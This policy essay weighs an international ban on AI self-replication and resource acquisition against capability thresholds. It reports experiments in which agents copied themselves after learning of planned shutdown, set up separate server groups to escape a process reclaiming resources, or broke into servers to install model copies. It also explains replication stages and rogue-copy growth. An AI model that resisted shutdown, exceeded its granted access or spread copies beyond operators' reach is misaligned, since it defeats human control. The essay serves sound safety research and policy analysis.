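# Prohibiting AI Training Aimed at Autonomous Self-Replication and Resource Acquisition

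## What it means for an AI system to copy itself and acquire resources

An AI system replicates itself when it starts a copy of itself on another machine and the copy can run without the original. It acquires resources when it obtains computing power, money, credentials or access that its operators did not grant it. Scientists and campaigners have proposed that nobody should build a system that can do either without human approval. Several international statements list self-replication among the "red lines" for AI, which are limits that nobody should cross whatever the benefit.

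One way to keep AI systems from copying themselves is to prohibit training aimed at that ability. But a system that copies itself uses skills that developers have other reasons to teach. Systems administrators rent servers, move large files, install software and keep services running every day, and AI companies want their agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) to do these things well. Whether a state can forbid training for self-replication when developers train the same skills for ordinary work depends largely on how self-replication works in practice, which the term itself does not make clear.

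### Where the concern came from

Self-copying programs are older than the worry about AI. A computer worm is hostile software that spreads from machine to machine over a network without human help. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage later that year. Both worms relied on a fixed set of security flaws, so owners could interrupt their spread by patching those flaws, as *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains. Mirai, which cut many users off from much of the internet in 2016, ran on hijacked routers and cameras. Its creators had to do new work for each type of chip, Georgia Tech worm researcher Michael Bailey told Engadget for *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026).

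WannaCry could not work out a new way in when the old one failed. An AI model might, and in 2023 ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR, gave that possibility a name. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, wrote of "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system has this ability to the extent that it can do four things on its own:

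- make money;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install itself on new systems and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy has failed and try another.

"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" tested four agents built from GPT-4 and an early Claude on twelve tasks, which it judged easier than actual self-replication and resource acquisition. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

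Those results are now out of date. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. The tests left out some security measures and did not show replication through commercial data centres, a limit that The Korea Times noted in *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

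The 2023 definition by Kinniment and colleagues has held up better than the 2023 scores. It does not require a system to be able to steal itself from its developer, a choice that matters for any ban. They wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk after somebody had leaked or stolen the model.

### What has to be copied

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a network, which training adjusts until the network performs better. The weights must be present wherever the model runs, but on their own they only turn an input into an output. To act, the model needs a harness (also called scaffolding), which is software that gives it tools such as a command line or a browser, a memory, and a loop in which it acts, observes the result and acts again.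 A copy also needs a prompt that sets its goal, or it would do nothing until someone typed one.

Nearly all of an AI system's file size is in its weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone can download and run) has 122 billion parameters, takes up about 119 gigabytes, and runs on two data-centre graphics processors that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. A one-gigabit connection can transfer the file in roughly a quarter of an hour, while running the copy for a month at that price costs about $3,600 to $5,800. Moving a copy is therefore cheap, but keeping it running is a continuing expense, which is why replication and resource acquisition so often come up together.

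With closed models, such as the main models of OpenAI and Anthropic, the company keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send requests to them. An agent built on such a model can copy its harness and prompt, but the copy still sends every request to the company and stops working when the company cuts off access. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) chose open-weight models for this reason in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Their working definition of self-replication requires the system to create a running, separate copy with the same functions, where "separate" means that the copy survives if the original goes down. A closed model can meet that standard only if its weights are copied outside the company.

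Some designs only partly fit the definition. Guan and colleagues built an experimental worm around an open-weight model and released it on an isolated network. On captured machines with a suitable GPU, the worm installed the whole model. On weaker devices it installed only an agent, which sent its questions to one of the captured GPU machines and could not reason without it. The Anthropic experiments pooled the computing power of several cheap devices to run a model. Bailey told Engadget that "self-replicating" was "somewhat of a misnomer" for this, because no device receives a complete copy. He is right about the single device, but if one group of devices can set up a second group that runs without it, the group as a whole has reproduced.

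### From one machine to the next

Replication follows the same stages whatever the design. The system obtains a machine, copies its weights there, starts the model, and keeps it running. The copy then repeats these stages.

Pan and colleagues scored the early part of this sequence. Their agents had to gain access to a target device, transfer the code and weights, install the model so that it answered requests, and start the harness around it. An attempt counted as a success when both the model and the harness responded. The copy must also keep running, but the methods for this are routine. One of the twelve ARC Evals tasks was to write a script that restarts the agent whenever its machine reboots, as operators of ordinary web services also do.

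The hard parts seem to be getting a machine and holding on to it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But it still thought models would probably fail in real conditions, partly because they struggled to reach new computing resources and keep access to them, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

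An AI system spreads when its copies go on to make copies of their own. Suppose each copy starts *R* further copies, on average, before somebody shuts it down. The *n*th generation then has an expected *R*ⁿ members for every original. If *R* is 1.5, the expected number in the tenth generation is about 58. If *R* is 0.8, it is about 0.1, and the line has probably died out. Defenders therefore need only keep *R* below one, which they can do without preventing every copy. Anything that makes machines harder to obtain or copies quicker to find lowers *R*.

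What a law would forbid depends heavily on how the system gets its next machine. In the mildest case, the system copies itself to a machine it has been given access to. Pan and colleagues gave their agents a target device, and 11 of the 32 systems they tested copied themselves there in at least one of ten trials. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters. This mostly tests whether a system can install software. Cloud services routinely start extra copies of a program when demand rises, and no one objects, because an operator has authorised the copies and can delete them.

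An AI system can also copy itself by breaking into other computers, and computer-crime law in most countries already covers people who arrange this. Guan and colleagues tested a worm that spreads this way. In 15 seven-day runs on a network of 33 machines, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines and reached as many as seven generations. The researchers had put common real-world weaknesses on every machine, so the proportion is weak evidence of how far such a worm would spread in a well-maintained company network.

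An agent could also rent its own server, which is the scenario behind the 2023 definition. It must earn or otherwise obtain money, open an account with a cloud company, and install itself on the server. This doesn't require a security failure, but the ARC Evals agents often failed to open accounts. For most of their tasks, the researchers gave them credentials for existing accounts.

Replication and resource acquisition can also occur separately, so a rule against only one would not cover the other. An agent with permission to start servers on its employer's cloud account could install a copy of itself there without obtaining anything it had not been granted. Another agent might use a password it happened to find to finish a report, without ever copying itself.

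### Capability and propensity

In most replication experiments, researchers tell the system to copy itself. This measures capability, which is whether a system can do something if it tries, rather than propensity, which is whether it tries without being told to.

Kinniment and colleagues report that when GPT-4 or Claude refused a step, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that the model would go ahead, and the run continued. In the run on the hardest kind of task, a simulated phishing attack, the overseer did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. This is a sound way to find out what a model could do for somebody who had removed its refusals, but it cannot show what the model would have done without the overseer's intervention.

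*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) frames propensity as the question of how often, and why, AI systems use capabilities that undermine control. There is much less evidence about propensity. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that it had found no sign of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Pan and colleagues describe cases in which a system copied itself without explicit instruction after discovering, during an unrelated task, that humans meant to shut it down. The researchers built that situation on purpose, so the cases show that the behaviour can occur under provocation but not how often it occurs in normal use.

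Even careful writers blur the difference between an AI system's capability to replicate itself and its propensity to do so. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, list autonomous replication among "dangerous propensities" in one paragraph of their summary and among "dangerous capabilities" in the next. They rate the evidence for it as "speculative", a label they apply here to two studies with opposing findings. The rating covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the 2026 experiments.

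A ban has to specify whether it covers a model's capability to copy itself and acquire resources or its propensity to do so. Training a model to manage servers raises its capability without necessarily affecting its propensity. But if the model is open-weight, anyone who downloads it can easily supply the missing propensity by instructing it to spread.

### How much of a model's making a training ban would reach

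Developers build an AI system in stages, only some of which are called "training." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as the stage that follows data collection. The model processes enormous amounts of text and other material for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and gains broad general knowledge. It learns much of what it knows about servers and networks at this stage, presumably from the same manuals and forum answers that human administrators read. It would be hard to call this training for replication, or to remove the relevant pages without making the model worse at programming.

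The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as a technician solving problems at a command line. After fine-tuning, or alternating with it, the developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and software strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Agents practise in training environments, each made up of a simulated computer, a task and a scoring rule. The most obvious target for a ban on training is probably an environment whose scoring rule rewards the model for getting a copy of itself running elsewhere. However, a rule that rewards moving a customer's database to a new server and checking that it works would exercise many of the same skills.

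After training, the developer or another company puts the model into a harness and connects it to tools. This step does not change the weights, so a prohibition that covers only training does not apply to it or to the prompt. With an open-weight model, training can continue after release, because anyone with the hardware can fine-tune the model and the original developer cannot recall the file.

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues warned that their scores were not an upper bound on the risk from a given model, because someone could later use it to build a more dangerous agent with better scaffolding, custom tools, or more fine-tuning. They also expected that fine-tuning could make existing models substantially more competent as agents, even if it wasn't aimed at replication.

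## The case for an international ban

The main proposals for a ban address what an AI system can do, what it does, or what a company may build and release. None mentions training aimed at self-replication. They all respond to the fear of permanently losing control of a system, but they would forbid rather different things.

### Who has proposed it

On 10 and 11 March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the five red lines they agreed on. The first concerns autonomous replication or improvement, and the others cover power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The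 *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page of FAR.AI, the research organisation whose project hosted the meeting, lists Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, among the signatories. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". This is the host's account, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything.

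In March 2025, nine members of a World Economic Forum council, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, published *AI red lines*, which lists nine possible limits on AI behaviour, starting with "No self-replication". The contributors acknowledged that the Beijing scientists had explored a similar concept and stressed that listing a red line did not mean they wanted it in law.

The best-known text is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations that September. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, "by the end of 2026". More than 200 scientists and politicians had signed at the launch (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*). The organisers now count over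 300 signatories, including 15 Nobel and Turing laureates and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, have also signed.

The call names no specific red line, so its signatories did not sign a ban on self-replication. Replication appears only in the accompanying questions and answers, among examples that the organisers say the campaign does not focus on endorsing. They also warn that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views, and they credit the replication example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists. Of the three groups, only the Beijing scientists proposed this line as their own, so the texts are not three separate endorsements.

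The Future Society returned to the subject in December 2025 at a closed-door meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries in London. Its report, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, sets out ideas that had notable support among the participants but not full consensus.

### What each text would forbid

| Text | On copying | On gathering resources |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | No system may "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | No system may act "to unduly increase its power and influence" |
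| World Economic Forum, March 2025 | Systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves" | Systems must not break into computers |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 (example only) | No "development and deployment" of systems that can replicate, or significantly improve themselves, without "explicit human authorization" | No general line |
| The Future Society, December 2025 | No separate line, though participants named replication as a risk | Advanced models get no direct access to the hardware they run on, nor to large financial or cloud services |

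The Beijing wording is the strictest on copying because it concerns ability. A system that could copy itself unaided would break the rule even if it never did so. The phrase "and assistance" means that human approval alone is not enough. Pan and colleagues told their agents to copy themselves, so a human had approved, but the 11 systems that succeeded appear to have done it without human help. On a literal reading, all 11 broke the rule. The scientists also extended the rule to new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so a model that builds a different but equally able model would break it too.

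The World Economic Forum's contributors define forbidden behaviours as things an AI system must not do, even when a person asks. Because this wording covers only conduct, a system that could copy itself but doesn't is compliant.

The example in the *Global Call* is a rule for companies. It drops the requirement of human assistance but still depends on what a system can do. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.2, signed the call. GLM-5.2 replicated in Zhou and Freeman's simplified tests, so Z.ai would arguably have had to stop work on it under the call's example.

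The word "unduly" in the Beijing text leaves largely open which kinds of resource acquisition would be prohibited. The London experts' proposal is far more concrete, but it would interfere with far more legitimate uses, since a business that wants an agent to manage its cloud account must give the agent access to a cloud service. Drafters of a ban would have to work out how well any of these wordings would sort real cases.

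### Copies that nobody can recall

Proponents mainly argue that self-replication would make mistakes harder to correct. A company can switch off a model that misbehaves on its own servers, but once copies are running on machines the company doesn't control, somebody has to find every one of them. The World Economic Forum contributors justify the red line on these grounds, arguing that replication undermines human control, particularly if the systems also evade shutdown. Participants in the London session thought the chance to intervene could vanish quickly once a system could secure its own survival.

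In a November 2024 threat model called "rogue replication", METR described how one escaped copy could become a large population. The AI model that Air and colleagues describe costs $3,600 to $5,800 a month in rent. As a rough calculation, suppose each copy earns enough in a month to pay its own rent and start one more copy, and nobody shuts any of them down. After ten months, one copy becomes 1,024, with a combined rent of roughly $3.7 million to $5.9 million a month. If investigators then remove 99% of them, about ten survive, and at the same growth rate there are over a thousand again seven months later.

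The income is the doubtful part, because a large population of copies would presumably find each further million dollars harder to earn than the last. A copy that cannot pay to rent its machines stops running without anyone having to find it. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute doubted whether models could get and keep machines, which is evidence against growth at anything like this pace, at least for that year's models. But the argument for a ban doesn't depend on fast growth. If a clean-up that misses a few copies has to start over, perhaps indefinitely, then preventing the first escape is worth much more than responding well to it.

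### A line that rivals could agree on

The *Global Call* describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Governments that compete over chips and markets still have a common interest in avoiding a disaster that would cross their borders. A graded approach to risk gives negotiators much more to argue about, because they have to settle which abilities to measure, whose test to use and what score is too high, and then settle these questions again when the tests go out of date. Supporters of red lines also worry that companies will reinterpret a vague limit whenever their next model comes close to it.

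Russell and the other World Economic Forum contributors said a good red line should be clear enough to measure, should apply everywhere, and should prohibit something obviously unacceptable. They admitted that several of their examples fall short. Countries define defamation and discrimination differently, for instance, and whether a piece of advice helps somebody build a weapon depends on what that person already knows. They did not list self-replication among the examples that fall short.

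The act of copying does look easier to define than defamation, because a second running copy either exists or it doesn't. But the Beijing scientists and the *Global Call* organisers wrote about the ability to replicate, which comes in degrees. Pan and colleagues set the bar at one success in ten trials. A regulator would have to decide how many successes, against how well defended a network, make a system "capable" of replicating. The red line would then depend on a threshold, and negotiators would again have to argue over tests and scores.

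### Little legitimate use

A ban should impose little burden if it exempts copying that a human has approved. A company that wants a second copy of its agent can start one or authorise it, so the exemption should allow nearly all useful copying. It is hard to think of a business that needs its agent to spread to places where nobody sent it. Militaries and intelligence agencies are more likely to have such a need.

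I think this is the proponents' most underrated point about unauthorised copying, but it gets weaker as the wording of the ban gets broader. The Beijing text requires human assistance as well as approval, which would rule out an agent whose owner has allowed it to add copies of itself overnight when demand rises. A ban on the ability to self-replicate would also cover systems whose developers only wanted them to administer servers well. Both the Beijing text and the *Global Call* example forbid self-improvement in the same sentence as replication, although AI companies have an obvious commercial use for models that help to build better models.

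### What a norm could do before anyone can enforce it

The Beijing scientists knew that nobody could yet police their red lines. They called for methods of testing systems against the lines to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them. In the meantime, they wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and to make access to global markets depend on a country's rules meeting an international standard. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. The *Global Call* organisers propose a similar division of labour, in which a treaty sets the rules, national regulators license and audit, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance.

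Some of this could begin without a treaty. Participants in The Future Society's session suggested that regulators start by measuring whether companies follow their published safety policies. An agreed rule might also help engineers who object to a project, since they could cite it.

The organisers' case for acting in 2026 rests partly on a forecast in a 2024 safety evaluation from Google DeepMind. The experts in that evaluation expected AI systems to become able to replicate and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 results make that forecast look reasonable, but don't settle it because they came from simplified tests.

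The organisers cite arms control as evidence that norms work. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes, and a coalition of smaller states and campaigners secured the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty although the largest military powers stayed out. The organisers also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a poor example because it had no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing.

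The landmine treaty is also a poor model for this ban. When a country stops laying mines, fewer people step on them, whatever other countries do. A self-replicating system released in a country outside the treaty could reach computers in countries that had joined. An agreement among willing states would help by reducing the number of places such a system might come from, but it would not protect those states from systems released elsewhere.

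### Bengio's ban on self-improvement

In September 2026, Bengio called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, BOL News reported. He argued that AI systems should not independently develop more capable successors if doing so could take them beyond meaningful human oversight. Each successor could then design the next. Anthony Aguirre, head of the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, told CityNews that this process speeds up as AI does more of the work (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026).

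Self-improvement differs from replication in that it produces a better system rather than more copies of the same one. Replication is dangerous because copies may end up where their operators cannot reach them. Self-improvement could happen inside one company's data centre, with the company's consent and without any copy leaving. A ban on replication would therefore not cover it, unless the drafters followed the Beijing scientists and counted a more capable successor as a kind of copy. Bengio signed the Beijing scientists' statement, and his new proposal addresses the half of its first red line that covers improvement.

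The two bans would also affect different people. A self-improvement ban would mainly affect the few companies at the frontier, in their most valuable area of research. Anthropic says that its model Claude now leads 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told CityNews that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The words "fully autonomous" are meant to exempt such work, and since OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they have not reached full autonomy, the ban would stop nothing they acknowledge doing today. It is hard to decide how much human involvement is enough, and the London experts expected governments and companies to claim that superficial oversight would do.

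Bengio still supports the wider goal. He told AFP on 15 September that the world must govern AI through institutions and treaties, as it does nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*. He warned of agents that could get past security barriers and "enter any company", a threat closer to concerns about replication than to those about self-improvement.

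### Where governments stand

The *Global Call* organisers hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would help to define a clear set. They then hoped that, by the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would invite treaty negotiations or a group of willing ministers would launch them. This was a softer goal than the one in the call, which was to have a treaty in operation with enforcement. The organisers' record of progress includes six workshops in five countries and talks with diplomats from over twenty, but no government endorsement of a ban on replication.

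With weeks left, the deadline looks certain to pass without an agreement. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. That puts the UN's target in late 2027, and the framework may not include red lines.

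The closest governments have come to a collective position is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders had endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They noted that AI systems had recently gained unauthorised access to real systems, which is a form of resource acquisition, but they did not propose banning it. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment and for UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when a system crosses defined capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life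 Institute, replied with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026), which also did not focus on resource acquisition, but on self-improvement.

In September, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would exchange good practice on testing models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. They are also setting up a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Bessent's November remarks did not mention self-replication, but the line could still be useful if a system began to spread across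 borders, because each government could contact the other directly.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent told CNBC. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) noted that the Chinese state agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". A replication ban would be consistent with that goal, as would almost any other safety measure. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither government put the military understanding in a written statement after the talks.

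At home, the White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that Euronews described as "morally binding" in *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of those terms deals with replication. The London experts had said that any universal red line on loss of control would first require coordination between Washington and Beijing. In Shenzhen, Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

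## The case for capability thresholds instead of a ban

The capability thresholds in the world leaders' statement of September 2026 follow a method that AI companies have used since 2023. The companies test what each new model can do and promise extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Under this rule, a developer may build a model that can copy itself, as long as the developer notices the ability in time and can contain the model.

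Replication was one of the first abilities to get a capability threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all since removed or demoted it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on thresholds instead of a ban.

### How a threshold rule works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's promises as "if-then" commitments, under which the company must protect a model better if it exceeds a certain level of ability. The original policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect that September, covered only catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

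The process starts with an evaluation, in which testers put the model in a harness and give it tasks that a self-replicating system would have to complete. They need to know the best the model can do, and a weak test can mislead them by understating its ability. Anthropic (2026), in its log of policy changes, admits that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.

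The developer also needs a trigger level. For Claude 3, Anthropic set it at half of the replication tasks, and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, according to *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a later Anthropic test that used five tasks and much the same scoring. Suppose the five tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent. A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts then has about a 5% chance of setting off the trigger. The chance rises to roughly 50% for a model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts, and to about 94% for one that succeeds in 15%. The trigger can therefore go off while the model still fails most of the time, which is sensible for an early warning. But IAPS objected that a pass mark like this is hard to translate into a level of risk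 to society, and this calculation doesn't resolve that objection.

When a model crosses the capability threshold, stricter safeguards apply. Anthropic called its stricter set AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It combines better security against theft of the model's weights with filters and access controls that limit what users can do. Security matters most for replication, because an independent copy needs the weights.

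The last step is deciding whether to release the model. Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so a model that reached a capability threshold before its safeguards were ready would have had to wait. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) assigns approval of such decisions to a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who is a company employee.

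### Why measure an ability rather than forbid it

An evaluation measures what a model can do, regardless of how it learned to do it. If a model picks up the ability to replicate while learning to write code, a competent test detects that ability even though a ban on training for replication doesn't cover it. A threshold also lets a regulator treat the same ability differently depending on how the model is secured and released. A model that can copy itself but is kept under strong security is less dangerous than a slightly weaker one that anybody can download, and a flat prohibition on the ability would treat the two alike.

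Thresholds are also easier to correct. Nobody in 2023 knew how good at replication a model had to be before it became a serious threat. A company can raise or lower a threshold as it learns more, much faster than governments could amend a treaty.

One problem with thresholds is that abilities can change faster than safeguards. Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, asked Claude models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of an open-weight model there. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of attempts, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 16%, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. The servers had a single easy flaw and no defences, so these rates would be lower against a real company. Still, the models would have gone from well below a 50% threshold to well above it within three months.

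*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds for automated AI research. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its co-authors work at Western and Chinese institutions. They started from the Beijing scientists' red line on self-improvement and found that nobody had settled what meaningful human approval would involve. They call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", but in practice the thresholds work as deadlines. Developers should already have security that stops a model from copying its own weights out by the time AI agents could improve themselves to catastrophic levels within about a year, with little computing power and little human help. The paper estimates that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

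Treating a threshold as a deadline for safeguards deals with the delay in theory. It also means spending money on safeguards for an ability that no model has yet shown, and a company under commercial pressure is most likely to put off that spending.

### What happened to the replication trigger

Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly and published a record of the changes. Under the first version, a model that could manage various precursors of autonomous replication counted as ASL-3 and needed the stricter safeguards. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would not automatically require the higher standard. Anthropic defined the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours, and mentioned replication only in parentheses,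 as another ability that might deserve similar attention. The company aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

Anthropic explains in its changelog that it had wanted some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and that it now believed replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered" did not call for ASL-3. This view was defensible in 2024, because a model that passes half of a set of preparatory tasks, each once in ten tries, is far from keeping itself running on rented servers. But the argument supports setting a higher threshold for replication, which Anthropic did not do.

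Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems that an organisation relies on, and one concerns automated research. The policy has no threshold for replication and no longer includes the checkpoint. Air and colleagues are therefore right that replication no longer triggers stricter safeguards at Anthropic, although version 2.0 had already ended the automatic trigger. The changelog gives no separate reason for dropping the checkpoint. Anthropic attributed the rewrite as a whole to competition, arguing that if one company paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

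Anthropic still covers the risk, but in a different document. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for February lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one of eight pathways to harm from sabotage, and rates the overall sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". By August the company had renamed the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month acknowledges that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that, at the sabotage threshold, Anthropic promises to describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring regardless of what competitors do. The 2023 policy, by contrast, promised specific protections.

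OpenAI took a similar route. Its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked "model autonomy", and the top level of that category included a model that could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction. OpenAI said it would not develop a model further while its risk stayed at that level after safeguards, which came close to a conditional ban. Version 2, in April 2025, moved replication to a list of "research categories", so that it "no longer gates releases", as Air and colleagues put it. OpenAI said the abilities on this list did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, which required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It is odd to leave out replication under the last criterion, because proponents of a ban worry about copies that nobody can recall.

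Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework originally had the most precise replication threshold of the three. In May 2024 it set a "critical capability level" for a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 revision dropped this level and added levels for instrumental reasoning, which concern whether a model could reason and evade detection well enough to undermine human control.

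All three changes came within about six months, and the companies gave up these triggers while models were improving quickly on the AI Security Institute's replication tests. Each company did keep or add a threshold for automated AI research, which they seem to have judged the greater danger. A model able to do that research would probably be able to copy itself too, but some of the models that copied themselves in Pan and colleagues' tests were far too small to run a research laboratory.

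### Shanghai's tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, still tests for replication as a separate risk. The framework it published with Concordia AI in 2025 sets a "yellow line", which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a "red line", which calls for the developer to suspend work. Because the red line leads to a prohibition, a government would not have to choose between thresholds and a ban.

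The laboratory updated its tests in February 2026 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put agents in charge of an online service on a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes, standard software for starting and stopping copies of a program. They told each agent to keep the service available and warned that the system might shut down running copies to save resources, but gave it no instruction to copy itself. An automated process then repeatedly shut copies down.

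Eighteen of the 21 model variants started at least one new copy in some of their runs, and six did so in every run. But adding copies to the original group didn't help for long, because the automated process kept shrinking that group. An agent had to set up a separate group instead, which only seven variants ever did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it most often, in 70% of runs. Some agents also used far more than they needed, and Claude Sonnet 4 went beyond three copies in 90% of its runs.

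In these results, the number of variants that cross the threshold depends heavily on where a regulator sets it. Eighteen cross it if starting any new copy counts, but only seven do if the copy must escape the process that is shutting the service down. An administrator with the same instructions would also have started more copies, so the lower threshold would mostly catch agents that were doing their job. The higher threshold is more meaningful because setting up a separate group does get around a decision to reclaim resources, but the agents could reasonably have read their instructions as permitting that too.

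The tests also do not meet the laboratory's own definition of self-replication, which includes the weights. GPT-4o, for example, is a closed model, so its copies did not include its weights. None of the models in the replication test is newer than mid-2025, although Liu and colleagues evaluated GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 elsewhere in their report. A threshold system needs results for the models that companies are about to release.

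### What the law asks for

Several governments have turned the companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties, though none has set a pass mark for replication.

The European Union's AI Act mentions models "making copies of themselves" among its examples of systemic risk, but only in a recital, which explains the law without creating a duty. The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers who sign its safety chapter must assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the code lists self-replication as one way this could happen. They must define risk tiers by what a model can do, decide which tiers are acceptable, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still meet the Act's underlying duties another way.

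California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law counts a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as such a risk, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report a loss of control that causes death or injury. An escaped copy that paid for its own server and hurt nobody would probably not be reportable on that ground, even though it would be easiest to stop at this stage.

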